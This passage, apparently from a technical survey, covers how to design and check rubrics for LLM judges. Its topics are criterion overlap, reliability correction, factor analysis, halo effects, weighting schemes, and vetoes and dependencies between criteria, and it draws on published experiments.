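More than one in six of the revisions chosen by behaviour alone failed a check on whether their wording still fitted the task. One reason is that $D$, like DR Tulu's rule for keeping criteria, rewards variation whether or not it reflects quality. A criterion that rewards bullet points could get an excellent value of $D$ because some models use them and others don't.

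The two zeros in the table follow from the method, which removes any criterion that fails the wording check. The accuracy figures are disappointing, since all four are close to chance and the best is ahead of the worst by only about 14 pairs. In this experiment, the evidence that testing behaviour alone lets in bad criteria is much stronger than the evidence that combining the two tests makes a judge more accurate.

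A full system called ARTS-Hybrid gives stronger evidence. It builds a tree, rejects candidate criteria with faulty wording, chooses among the rest by their behaviour, and checks the final list for gaps and duplicates. With GLM-4.7-Flash as the judge, it beat judging without criteria by 1.2 to 10.1 points on all six benchmarks that Qian and colleagues tried. It also raised the newer Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on JudgeBench from 77.1% to 85.7%, so good criteria can still help a recent judge.

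In a further test, removing the wording check lowered accuracy on all four benchmarks, by 1.5 to 14 points. Removing the behavioural check lowered it on three of them, by 0.6 to 6.2 points, and raised it by 0.5 on the fourth. If only one check is feasible, the wording check is probably the better choice. It also takes much less work because it needs no sample answers.

One published example uses a school question about the book *Hidden Figures*. Criteria written in one attempt included a single criterion for connecting an article to both Chapter One and the Prologue. ARTS-Hybrid gave each connection its own criterion and dropped a requirement for complete sentences that was not in the question. But it also wrote one criterion asking for details to support the Chapter One connection and another asking for evidence to support the connections in general. An answer with no evidence would fail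 both, so the same fault would count twice despite the system's checks for duplicates.

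## Testing whether two criteria measure different qualities

A judge's scores on two criteria can rise and fall together because the criteria mean the same thing, because two different qualities tend to occur together, or because the judge shows a halo effect. Only a shared meaning is a reason to merge the criteria.

Overlap in wording and overlap in scores are different things, and a pair of criteria can have either without the other:

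| | Scores usually match | Scores often differ |
|---|---|---|
| Similar wording | "Easy to read" and "simple to read": probably one quality. | "Says what the plant takes in" and "says what the plant gives out": two requirements. |
| Different wording | "Puts the steps in order" and "uses familiar words": two qualities that occur together, or a halo effect. | "Holds a child's interest" and "is accurate": two qualities. |

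EvalLM's merging prompt and RIFT's redundancy score use only the wording, so neither can tell the two columns apart.

### Correcting a correlation for unreliable scores

Random errors in scoring hide some of the overlap between two criteria. If a judge gives the same explanation a 3 for Clarity in one run and a 4 in the next, its Clarity scores can't follow its Simplicity scores perfectly, even if the two criteria mean exactly the same thing. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a correction, which divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

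$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}}$$

Here $r_{xy}$ is the correlation between the scores on the two criteria, and $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are their reliabilities. Suppose Clarity and Simplicity in the original photosynthesis rubric correlate at 0.72, and each has a reliability of 0.80. The corrected correlation is 0.72/0.80, or 0.90. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two sets of scores have in common, so the correction raises that share from 52% to 81%.

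An author could get these numbers as follows:

1. Collect a large set of outputs that range from bad to good, preferably from several models.
2. Have two judges score every output on both criteria.
3. For each criterion, correlate the two judges' scores. This is its reliability.
4. Correlate the first judge's Clarity scores with the second judge's Simplicity scores, then do the reverse, and average the two results.
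5. Divide that average by the square root of the product of the reliabilities.

Step 4 uses a different judge for each criterion because the formula assumes that the errors in the two sets of scores are independent. A single judge that overrates an explanation may overrate it on both criteria, and dividing by the reliabilities then magnifies the mistake. Using two judges prevents one judge's errors from affecting both sets of scores, but it doesn't remove a bias that both judges share, such as a bias toward long answers.

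Running one judge twice gives a less useful kind of reliability. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, a study of essay marking, Sunkavalli (2026) found that one judge model gave identical scores when rerun with the randomness in its output turned off. Its reliability by this measure is 1, so the correction would change nothing, even though another judge might well disagree with it.

The corrected value depends heavily on the reliabilities. If they were 0.70 instead of 0.80, the corrected correlation between Clarity and Simplicity would be 1.03, which is impossible.

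### Factor analysis

Checking criteria one pair at a time becomes unwieldy when there are many. Factor analysis looks for a few hidden qualities, called factors, that could have produced the correlations among all the criteria. Each criterion has a loading on each factor, usually between −1 and 1, that measures how closely its scores follow that factor. If several criteria load strongly on the same factor and on no other, their scores carry much the same information.

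In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), GPT-4o judged chatbot answers on five criteria. An analysis of its 12,000 judgements found three factors, which the paper names Quality, Accuracy and Brevity.

| Criterion | Quality | Accuracy | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Completeness | 0.84 | 0.36 | −0.31 |
| Style | 0.81 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| Conciseness | −0.10 | −0.02 | 0.60 |
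| Safety | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.02 |

In this kind of analysis, multiplying two criteria's loadings on each factor and adding the products gives their predicted correlation. It is about 0.85 for correctness and completeness, about 0.90 for completeness and style, and close to zero for correctness and conciseness. GPT-4o therefore judged conciseness as a separate quality but hardly distinguished completeness from style.

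The factors explain only 4% of the variation in safety scores. Safety may be distinct from the other criteria, or most of the questions may have been unlikely to elicit unsafe answers.

Three factors are too many for five criteria, because the analysis has to estimate 12 independent loadings from 10 correlations. The exact loadings, and especially the separate Accuracy factor, are therefore not very reliable. The contrast between conciseness and the three criteria that load on Quality is much clearer.

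### HUMAINE: from 30 measures to four

A larger factor analysis determined the criteria for HUMAINE, a comparison of chatbots by members of the public. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes a pilot study in which 514 people in the United States each did six everyday tasks, such as planning meals, using a different model for each. Participants rated their experience on 30 measures. Seven were broad (such as helpfulness), 21 were narrower parts of those seven (such as comprehensiveness), and two were separate.

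Petrova and colleagues had planned to group the measures under five factors: task effectiveness, communication quality, reasoning and understanding, adaptiveness, and trust and safety. They tested this grouping with confirmatory factor analysis, which checks how well a structure chosen in advance fits the data. Some of the estimated correlations between factors were above 1, including the one between task effectiveness and reasoning, which was 1.006.

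A true correlation cannot exceed 1, but the analysis can produce an estimate above 1 because it estimates the correlation between two factors after allowing for error in the individual ratings, much as Spearman's correction does. If the ratings barely distinguish two factors, the estimate falls near 1, and a small error can push it higher than 1. Petrova and colleagues concluded that the two factors were indistinguishable in their data.

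A value above 1 can also mean that the model is wrong in some other way. Participants rated broad qualities and then parts of those qualities, so a careless or generous answer to one question may have carried over to the next. An analysis that treats such errors as independent will overestimate the overlap. Either way, 1.006 is a sign that the planned five factors don't fit, so it shouldn't be read as a precise measurement of how similar two qualities are.

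The researchers then let the analysis find the factors itself, with three, four and five factors in turn. The versions with three and five produced Heywood cases, another impossible result, in which the factors explain more than 100% of the variation in a measure. The four-factor version was more stable, and they settled on four criteria:

| Criterion | Measures | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|
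| Core task performance and reasoning | 8 | 0.969 |
| Interaction fluidity and adaptiveness | 6 | 0.960 |
| Communication style and presentation | 6 | 0.893 |
| Trust, ethics and safety | 8 | 0.925 |

Cronbach's alpha is high when the measures within a group rise and fall together, but it doesn't show that the groups differ from one another. If someone split eight measures of one quality into two groups of four, both groups could have a very high alpha.

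Petrova and colleagues chose their final criteria partly by judgement. They found that adaptiveness was closely related to task performance and reasoning, but gave it its own criterion because they wanted to balance the statistics against the value of finer categories.

The main study gives better evidence that people can tell the four criteria apart. In it, 23,404 people compared 28 models two at a time. Grok 3 ranked second on core task performance but eighth on both communication style and interaction fluidity. If participants had repeated their overall impression on every criterion, Grok 3's ranks would have been much closer together.

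The criterion "trust, ethics and safety" had seemed relatively distinct in the pilot, but 65% of comparisons on it ended in a tie, compared with 10% of comparisons on the overall winner. A criterion can therefore measure something different from the others but rarely help to choose between two chatbots.

### Changing one quality at a time

Correlations and factor analysis show which scores move together, but not why. A more direct test is to edit a text so that only one quality changes, then see which scores move. Hu and colleagues did this by damaging texts, and found that GPT-3.5 often lowered scores for criteria the damage should not have affected.

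Suppose a child is given this explanation: "Leaves catch sunlight. They use it to turn water and air into sugar. The plant uses the sugar to grow." One edit replaces "catch" with "absorb", "use" with "utilise" and "turn" with "convert". Another moves the last sentence to the beginning, so the child reads about "the sugar" before learning where it comes from.

| Edit | Step-by-step clarity | Simplicity |
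|---|---|---|
| Harder words in the same order | Should stay the same | Should fall |
| The same words in a worse order | Should fall | Should stay the same |

If both scores fall after each edit, the judge isn't distinguishing the two criteria. If only the score for the edited quality falls each time, the judge can distinguish them, and a high correlation on ordinary explanations probably means that the two qualities occur together. If neither score falls, the judge may not be detecting the edits.

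The test works only if each edit changes only one quality. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, an August 2026 study of judges that assess whether scientific claims go further than their evidence, Chen and colleagues used one model to write the edits and a model from a different family to check that each changed only what it was supposed to. Three people then compared the sentences without knowing which was the original. An edit meant to alter the verdict counted only if most of them saw the intended change, and 246 of 288 passed. The judges came from a third set of model families, so no model assessed its own edits.

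Even so, when Chen and colleagues asked the model for harmless padding, it added phrases such as "as is well known", which make a claim of their own. In a first batch of 46 padded sentences, 67.4% were judged by a majority of annotators to have changed in meaning. A program that blocked such phrases reduced this share to 10.9%. The annotators still disagreed about whether describing something more exactly changes what a sentence claims, so the researchers excluded both kinds of edit that added length.

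A judge that always changed its verdict would detect every change that matters, so a high detection rate means little unless the judge also ignores harmless changes. When the judges were set to be steady under harmless edits, Claude Haiku 4.5 detected the most changes that mattered (56.1%) and Llama 4 Scout detected the fewest (9.3%).

The edits also showed that a single criterion covered two qualities. Some edits extended a claim to more situations, for example from one river basin to all of them, while others made the claim more forceful, such as by deleting "may". People recognised both kinds equally well, but the judges noticed 38.3% of the extended claims and only 26.2% of the more forceful ones. All seven judges noticed a larger share of the extended claims, though for one the difference was tiny.

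A single criterion about overstated claims therefore penalizes one fault more than the other, which is a reason to consider splitting it. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the judges could distinguish two such criteria. Testing this would require scoring both criteria after every edit, as in the table for Clarity and Simplicity.

### When correlated criteria should stay separate

HUMAINE's researchers dropped distinctions that the ratings didn't support. A benchmark of consulting work from May 2026 shows what such a step can lose. Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, gave 70 tasks to three AI research agents, which made 210 attempts in all. Former management consultants scored each attempt from 0 to 3 on five criteria, with one consultant per attempt. The scores had these correlations:

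| | Data integrity | Analytical rigor | Relevance and focus | Execution precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical rigor | 0.62 | | | |
| Relevance and focus | 0.54 | 0.58 | | |
| Execution precision | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.56 | |
| Format and deliverability | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

The correlations average 0.60, which Asthana and colleagues take as a sign of two or three underlying qualities, though they haven't yet run a factor analysis. They also have no figure for how well two consultants would agree, so nobody can correct the correlations for unreliability. If the reliabilities were 0.90, correction would raise the highest correlation from 0.74 to 0.82. If they were 0.75, it would raise it to 0.99.

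A few complete failures probably account for some of the overlap. OpenAI's agent, o3-deep-research, received 35 zeros on seven attempts, so each must have scored zero on all five criteria. An agent that crashes or produces an unusable report scores badly on every criterion, which raises every correlation without showing that the criteria measure the same quality. Recalculating the table without such attempts would be worthwhile.

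The strongest correlation, between data integrity and execution precision, also has a plausible cause other than shared meaning. Data integrity measures whether the facts and figures are accurate, and execution precision measures whether the agent carries out the requested operations correctly. An agent that makes up its input figures will usually get the final calculation wrong too, but an agent can start from the right figures and make an arithmetic mistake.

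The benchmark accepts an attempt if it has no zeros, averages at least 2.5 on the five criteria, and passes at least 80% of a separate list of yes/no checks. Of the 59 attempts that passed enough checks, 12 scored below 2 on exactly one criterion, and all 12 were rejected. The low score was for execution precision in five cases, data integrity in four and format in three. Execution precision and data integrity are the two most strongly correlated criteria, yet in at least nine otherwise fairly good attempts, one scored below 2 and the other didn't. Merging them into a single score would have made it harder to see what was wrong with those attempts.

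Neither analytical rigor nor relevance was ever the only criterion with a low score. Asthana and colleagues argue that the two still measure something distinct because they correlate with acceptance at 0.47 and 0.34. This argument is weak because the acceptance rule includes both scores, so they would correlate with acceptance even if they duplicated other criteria. There is therefore a good case for keeping the other three criteria separate, but the case for these two is unproven.

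The count of 12 may also overstate how often one criterion decided the outcome. An attempt with scores of 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3 would fail even if the 1 became a 3, because its average would be only 2.4. A clearer test would be to remove each criterion in turn, apply the acceptance rule again, and read the attempts whose result changed.

Correlated criteria should stay separate if the cases where they disagree are important, even if those cases are rare. Suppose "What the explanation says is true" and "A child can safely follow the explanation" get the same verdict on 98 of 100 explanations. The other two are correct that a plant's energy comes from the sun, but also include an instruction to look at the sun. Merging the criteria would hide the two explanations that most need attention.

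Two correlated criteria should also stay separate if the outputs are likely to change, because the correlation describes only one set of outputs and may not hold for others. For example, explanations by today's models that use familiar words may nearly always have a sensible order too. If a developer therefore drops the criterion about order and then uses the rubric to train a model, the model loses no points for putting simple sentences in a confusing order.

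Before merging two criteria, an author can try to describe an output that deserves a high score on one and a low score on the other. This is almost impossible for "easy to read" and "simple to read", so they can become one criterion. But an output can easily have good order and poor word choice, so the author should keep those two criteria separate and check whether the judge can tell them apart.

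### Measuring the halo effect

Scores on different criteria can be highly correlated without a halo effect, because good writers tend to be good at several things. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to predict each score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the criterion's difficulty. The measure of halo is the average correlation between the remainders, which are the parts of the scores that these three factors don't explain. If a judge's remainders are positive on all criteria for one essay and negative on all of them for another, something other than the three factors is moving the scores together.

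The study registered its hypotheses before collecting data. Twelve judge models scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, using the exam's five official criteria. The models' halo averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Sunkavalli calculated the same measure for trained human markers on two sets of English essays. It was near zero on one set, 0.26 on the other and 0.15 overall. The models' average exceeded the overall human figure by slightly more than 0.10, the difference the study had set in advance as meaningful.

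But the models and the people had marked different essays, in different languages and on different criteria. Sunkavalli then had 11 of the models score the same English essays as the people, on the same criteria, and the result reversed:

| Essays | Models' halo | Median model | Two human markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English set 7 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| English set 8 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

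On each set, one of the two human markers showed at least as much halo as every model. The registered plan didn't include this follow-up, and Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved.

That caution seems right, because the human figures also changed. The same people's scores gave a halo of at most 0.26 when Sunkavalli analysed them alone, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when the analysis included the models. This is probably because the analysis estimates each essay's overall quality from the scores of 11 models and two people, so the estimate mostly reflects the models' scores. If a person rates an essay higher than the models do, all of that person's scores for it will look too high, which counts as halo. The follow-up may therefore be biased in the models' favour.

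Another comparison, with a weaker design, also seems to show more halo in people. *DeanLLM* (Qian, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied feedback that language models had written on computer science assignments. People scored 200 pieces of feedback on 16 criteria, and a version of GPT-4.1 trained on some of their scores rated 2,000 other pieces. The people's scores on several criteria rose and fell together, while the model's were mostly close to uncorrelated. The researchers suggest that people judge feedback as a whole, while the model applies each criterion separately.

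A simpler explanation is that the judging model gave nearly everything top marks. On the six criteria about the content of the feedback, its average scores for the different models that wrote the feedback were between 91 and 99 out of 100. When scores hardly vary, their correlations can be low even if the criteria measure the same quality. Low correlations are good evidence that criteria are distinct only if the scores on each criterion vary and are reliable, since a judge that scored every criterion at random would also produce correlations near zero.

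### Judging criteria together or separately

One way to reduce the halo effect is to have the judge score each criterion in a separate request, without its other scores in the context. Sunkavalli tried this with six of the cheaper models on the Portuguese essays. The halo fell for five of the six models, and the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

Some of that drop may come from random variation in the models' scores between requests. When a model scores all five criteria in one response, a chance lenient reading can raise all five scores, but separate requests have independent errors. Either way, the separate scores give a better picture of an essay's particular strengths and weaknesses, though the test didn't show that they were closer to the correct scores.

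Scoring each criterion in a separate request also doesn't prevent a judge from responding to the wrong quality in the text. GPT-3.5 confused criteria in Hu and colleagues' experiment even though it scored them one at a time.

Whether judges score criteria together or one at a time seems to matter less if the aim is only to rank models. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had judges score answers on five criteria together and then one at a time. The order of the models stayed much the same, but the scores changed a lot, so scores from one method can't be compared with scores from the other.

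Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, used both methods on nine sets of human-labelled outputs, including essays, chemistry answers and medical advice. They mainly wanted to compare three inexpensive language models with "decision models", which return only a probability for each possible answer. The decision models were often about as accurate as the language models, and both kinds tended to make the same mistakes. Both findings held whether the language models were given the whole rubric at once or one criterion at a time.

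This result is reassuring for comparisons between judges, but it doesn't test for halo. A judge can be equally accurate on average with both methods and still give one output scores that are too similar across criteria. According to Rao and Callison-Burch, separate requests also cost more, though not in proportion to the number of criteria. They are worth the money when someone will act on the individual scores, for instance by telling a student to work on structure rather than grammar.

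### How far the criteria explain the overall verdict

Many rubrics ask the judge for an overall verdict as well as a score on each criterion. If the verdict follows from the criteria, it should be possible to predict it from the scores. Feuer and colleagues measure this with a regression, which finds the weights that predict the verdict best:

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta_j f_{ij} + \epsilon_i$$

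Here $o_i$ is the overall verdict on output $i$, $f_{ij}$ is its score on criterion $j$, $\beta_j$ is the weight of that criterion, and $\epsilon_i$ is the part of the verdict that the scores don't predict. The measure, which the paper calls schematic adherence, is the share of the variation in verdicts that the regression explains:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (o_i - \hat{o}_i)^2}{\sum_i (o_i - \bar{o})^2}$$

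In this formula, $\hat{o}_i$ is the predicted verdict and $\bar{o}$ is the average verdict. If a judge always averaged its criterion scores to reach the verdict, $R^2$ would be 1. Feuer and colleagues also fit a version in which the effect of one criterion can depend on the score for another, and use whichever version explains more of the variation in verdicts.

They applied the measure to Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from chatbot users. Four judges compared answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. The table gives the share of variation in the verdicts that the criteria left unexplained:

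| Judge | Unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87–91% |

For the last of these, the verdict was almost unrelated to the criteria. Feuer and colleagues conclude that such judges don't follow their rubric. A judge might, for example, prefer answers with a confident tone, which isn't one of the five criteria.

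Part of the gap could have less damaging explanations. The prompt told the judges to weight each criterion according to the kind of question. A judge that gave more weight to correctness in mathematics and to style in a poem would be following its instructions, but the regression uses the same weights for every question, so the difference would count as unexplained. Random variation in the verdicts also adds to the unexplained share. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, later used that share as a measure of bias, which is reasonable only if these other causes contribute little to it.

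A high $R^2$ doesn't prove that a judge is good either. If a judge copies one overall impression into every score, the criteria will predict its verdict perfectly. GPT-3.5 has the second-lowest unexplained share in the table, although Hu and colleagues found it poor at distinguishing between criteria. Interpreting $R^2$ therefore also requires looking at the correlations between criteria.

Averaged over the four judges, those correlations exceeded 0.93 for most pairs of criteria, and Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges could hardly distinguish the five criteria. Correlations this high would be less surprising for rankings of models than for scores on single answers, because averaging over many answers reduces random variation and strong models tend to do well on most criteria. *Style Outweighs Substance* analysed single judgements on the same benchmark and found that conciseness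 was almost unrelated to correctness.

Arena-Hard Auto then turns the verdicts into one rating per model, and the criteria explain nearly all the variation in those ratings. Feuer and colleagues argue that this conversion hides the judges' inconsistency. Some of the increase in explained variation is legitimate, since random errors on single questions should cancel out over 500 questions. But if a judge consistently favours a quality that isn't in the rubric, more questions won't remove the effect.

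An author can estimate how much of the unexplained share is random by running the judge twice and comparing its verdicts. If the two sets of verdicts correlate at 0.70, criterion scores from another run should explain at most about 70% of the variation. An $R^2$ of 0.60 would then leave only 10 percentage points for hidden preferences, changing weights and errors in the criterion scores, compared with 60 points if $R^2$ were 0.10.

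## Combining criterion scores and comparing them with an overall judgement

Most evaluators combine the scores on separate criteria with a weighted sum:

$$S = w_1 g_1 + w_2 g_2 + \dots + w_m g_m$$

Here $g_k$ is the output's score on criterion $k$ and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight. An ordinary average gives each of the $m$ criteria a weight of $1/m$.

When criteria overlap, as Clarity and Simplicity do, the quality they share gets the weight of both. Better weights could correct this, but people don't always choose good ones. For example, some of the expert rubrics Aich and colleagues studied may have their weights backwards. Shen and colleagues therefore derive weights from the criteria's scores, as the last step of their method for splitting broad criteria.

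### How overlap limits the value of more criteria

Suppose a judge compares two answers, one of which really is better. Each criterion gives a verdict, which counts as positive if it favours the better answer and negative if it favours the worse one. Three quantities describe these verdicts:

- $\mu$ is the list of the criteria's average verdicts. A criterion with a larger $\mu_k$ is more informative.
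- $\Sigma$ is a table of the errors, meaning the differences between the verdicts and their averages. It has the variance of each criterion's errors on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere.
- $w$ is the list of weights.

The weighted total has an average of $w^\top\mu$, the sum of each weight times its $\mu_k$. Its variance, $w^\top\Sigma w$, includes the covariances between criterion scores as well as their individual variances, so it grows when errors in the scores tend to go in the same direction.

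The judge chooses the wrong answer if the errors push the total below zero. Write $\Delta$ for the average and $V$ for the variance. If large errors are as rare as in a normal distribution, then for any positive number $\lambda$ the probability of this is at most

$$e^{-\lambda\Delta + \lambda^2 V/2}$$

The limit is lowest when $\lambda = \Delta/V$, which gives

$$P(\text{wrong}) \le e^{-\Xi/2}, \qquad \Xi = \frac{(w^\top\mu)^2}{w^\top\Sigma w}$$

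So Shen and colleagues look for weights that make $\Xi$ large. Their bound assumes that every criterion favours the better answer on average and that no two criteria have perfectly correlated errors. The first assumption is more doubtful, because carelessly written criteria can reward worse answers.

In this example, three equally informative criteria each have an error variance of 1. The errors of the first two have a correlation of 0.9, and those of the third are independent. With a weight of 1 on each criterion, the weighted sum has a mean of $3\mu$ and a variance of 3 + 2 × 0.9, or 4.8, so $\Xi$ is $9\mu^2/4.8$. The last column of the table gives the actual error rate if $\mu$ is 1 and the errors are normally distributed.

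| Weights | $\Xi$ | Wrong choices |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (1, 1, 1) | $1.875\mu^2$ | 8.5% |
| One of the overlapping pair deleted (1, 0, 1) | $2.00\mu^2$ | 7.9% |
| Shen and colleagues' rule (0.73, 0.73, 1) | $2.00\mu^2$ | 7.9% |
| Best possible (0.53, 0.53, 1) | $2.05\mu^2$ | 7.6% |

Even the best weights prevent fewer than one mistake in 100 comparisons, and deleting a criterion does almost as well.

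Overlap matters more in long lists. If all $m$ criteria are equally informative and the errors of any two correlate at $\rho$, they are equivalent to only $m/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent criteria. Shen and colleagues' method starts with an average of 7.4 criteria and ends with about 20. With $\rho$ at 0.3, those are equivalent to about 2.5 and 3 independent criteria. Reweighting can't improve on this, because equal weights are already the best for interchangeable criteria.

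### Checking the weighting rule

The best weights are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, but $\mu$, which measures how informative each criterion is, can't be known without answers that people have already judged. Shen and colleagues use $\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$ instead, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. This converts the criteria into uncorrelated combinations with equal variance, a step called whitening, and gives each combination the same weight.

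Their proof justifies the rule as a hedge against the worst case, in which all the information is in one of the $m$ combinations and the author doesn't know which. Spreading the weight evenly is then the safest choice. The argument holds if each combination favours the better answer, but this doesn't follow from each criterion favouring it. In the example, the assumption fails if one of the two overlapping criteria is only half as informative as the other. The rule still gives them equal weights, and $\Xi$ is $1.45\mu^2$, where $\mu$ is the value for the two stronger criteria. Deleting the weaker criterion would raise $\Xi$ to $2.00\mu^2$.

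A second problem is that $\Sigma$ in the bound describes errors, but the rule estimates it from scores, since finding the errors would require knowing which answers are better. The scores of good criteria correlate even when their errors don't, because good criteria usually favour the better answer. Suppose two criteria each favour the better answer 90% of the time, a third does so 55% of the time, and their errors are independent. If $\Sigma$ is estimated from these verdicts, the rule gives the third criterion about a quarter more weight than either of the good ones.

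The estimate also needs many scored answers. Eight answers are too few to determine the correlations among 20 criteria. The resulting table has no inverse, so a program would need a further assumption to calculate the weights.

### What the weights add in practice

Despite these problems, whitened weights did best in all of Shen and colleagues' main tests. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the judge chose the better answer:

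| Judge and test | Equal weights | Weights chosen by a model | Whitened weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, JudgeBench | 70.0 | 72.4 | 73.3 |
| GPT-4o, PPE | 71.2 | 72.6 | 73.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | 61.1 | 63.5 | 64.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, PPE | 68.2 | 69.7 | 70.9 |

The gain over equal weights for GPT-4o on JudgeBench is only about 12 pairs, but there is also a gain on the much larger PPE, of 2.5 points. Whitening helped most when the splitting process ran longest. When it stopped after 20 rejected criteria instead of 15, GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench was 66.3% with equal weights and 73.1% with whitened ones. This is consistent with the extra criteria mostly repeating earlier ones.

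Qian and colleagues kept the criteria and verdicts fixed, changed only how they combined the verdicts, and found almost no benefit. Whitening lowered accuracy from 73.2% to 72.2% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, and raised it from 73.0% to 73.3% with Llama 3.1 405B. Combining the scores category by category, following a tree of criteria, lowered accuracy by 0.6 and 1.7 points.

The baseline is one likely reason for the difference. Qian and colleagues started from weights that a model had chosen by rating each criterion's importance from 1 to 5, and Shen and colleagues gained only 0.9 to 1.3 points over such weights. The criteria also differed. Experts wrote the ones in Qian and colleagues' test. RubricBench, one of the test's two sources, mostly has four to six criteria per request, which leaves less duplication to correct. Shen and colleagues' method produces long lists with some obvious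 duplicates. Nobody has tested these explanations by applying both sets of weights to both kinds of criteria.

### Giving uncertain verdicts less weight

Weights can also reflect how certain a verdict is. A judge can check a word limit reliably but may waver over whether the tone is warm, and in an equally weighted sum both verdicts count the same. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, propose weights based on conformal prediction, a method that uses past errors to set limits on how often a procedure will fail. It works as follows:

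1. The judge applies each yes/no criterion six times, with six wordings of the instructions that mean the same thing. The majority verdict counts.
2. The program measures how far the share of "yes" verdicts is from the majority verdict, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. If five of six are "yes", the distance is 1/6.
3. It compares this with about 2,000 earlier judgements for which the correct verdict is known, measuring the distance of each from the correct verdict.
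4. The weight is the share of those earlier distances that are at least as large, with 1 added to both the count and the total.

If 600 of 2,000 earlier judgements were at least 1/6 away from the correct verdict, a five-to-one vote gets a weight of 601/2001, or 0.30. A unanimous vote always gets a weight of 1, even if it is wrong. With six wordings there are only four possible weights, one for each way the vote can divide.

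The method mathematically guarantees that, for any $\alpha$, the probability that a verdict is correct and still gets a weight of $\alpha$ or less is at most $\alpha$. This limits how often correct verdicts get low weights but doesn't ensure that wrong ones lose weight, since the guarantee would hold even if every verdict had a weight of 1. It also requires new judgements to resemble the earlier ones, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that they may not during training, as a model's answers change.

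Even so, Pan and colleagues' weights beat equal weights in all 15 combinations of three 2026 judge models and five sets of answer pairs. The gains ranged from 1.5 to 13.4 percentage points, with a median of 4.2. Taking the majority of six verdicts accounts for only part of the gain. For DeepSeek V4 Pro on ResearchQA, a set of research questions, accuracy was 63.3% with one verdict per criterion, 64.5% with majority verdicts and equal weights, and 69.8% with the full method.

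The source of the criteria mattered far more than the weights. With equal weights, Qwen 3.8 Max chose correctly in 79.1% of RubricBench pairs using human-written criteria and 53.8% using model-written ones. The new weights raised these figures to 81.9% and 55.1%.

In training, the reported gains are much larger. Switching from equal weights to the new weights in the reward raised the win rate of Qwen 3 8B, a small model, on Arena-Hard from 61.9% to 76.5%, and its accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 55.1% to 65.7%. These effects are surprisingly large for a change in weights, so the experiment needs repeating. The method also takes six times as many judgements, and it doesn't correct for overlap.

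### When a sum is the wrong form

Some faults should outweigh any number of strengths. Suppose an explanation of photosynthesis for a child gets 5 for clarity, accuracy and engagement but 1 for safety, because it tells the child to look at the sun. Its average is 4, and a safe but duller explanation could easily average less.

A large enough weight on safety can prevent this, but in a rubric with nine other yes/no criteria worth a point each, safety would need more than 9 points to ensure that no dangerous explanation beats a safe one. It is simpler to use a veto, which gives zero to any explanation that fails on safety, or rejects it whatever its total. Asthana and colleagues' acceptance rule for consulting work does this by rejecting any attempt with a zero on one of its five criteria. But a veto makes the judge's mistakes more serious. If the judge wrongly fails one safe explanation in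 20, those explanations get zero or are rejected, however well they do on the other criteria.

Adding up the scores also fails when one criterion applies only if another is met. An explanation shouldn't earn credit for a vivid example of where plants get their energy if it says the energy comes from soil, and it shouldn't lose points for omitting a safety warning if it doesn't suggest an experiment. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes GEAR, a method that builds these dependencies into the score.

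In GEAR, a language model reads the request and the rubric and marks which criteria depend on which. Each link has a retention factor $\lambda$, the share of a criterion's score that remains if the criterion it depends on isn't met. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 if the second criterion doesn't apply at all without the first. The adjusted score of criterion $i$ is

$$\hat{q}_i = p_i \prod_{j} \left(\hat{q}_j + (1-\hat{q}_j)\lambda_{ji}\right)$$

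where $p_i$ is the judge's score from 0 to 1 and the product covers every criterion $j$ that $i$ depends on. GEAR then puts the adjusted scores into the usual weighted sum.

Suppose the judge gives 0.9 for the vivid example but only 0.2 for correctly stating where the energy comes from, and the second criterion is a strong prerequisite for the first. The example's adjusted score is 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2), or about 0.32. A plain sum would count the full 0.9, and a strict gate would count none of it.

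The same formula can express a softer veto. If every other criterion depends on safety with a retention factor of 0, and the judge scores safety at 0.9, the other criteria keep 90% of their scores.

Lv and colleagues trained two small models with each way of combining scores, three times each, and tested them on medical conversations, writing and legal reasoning. The table gives the average score:

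| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Strict gates | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

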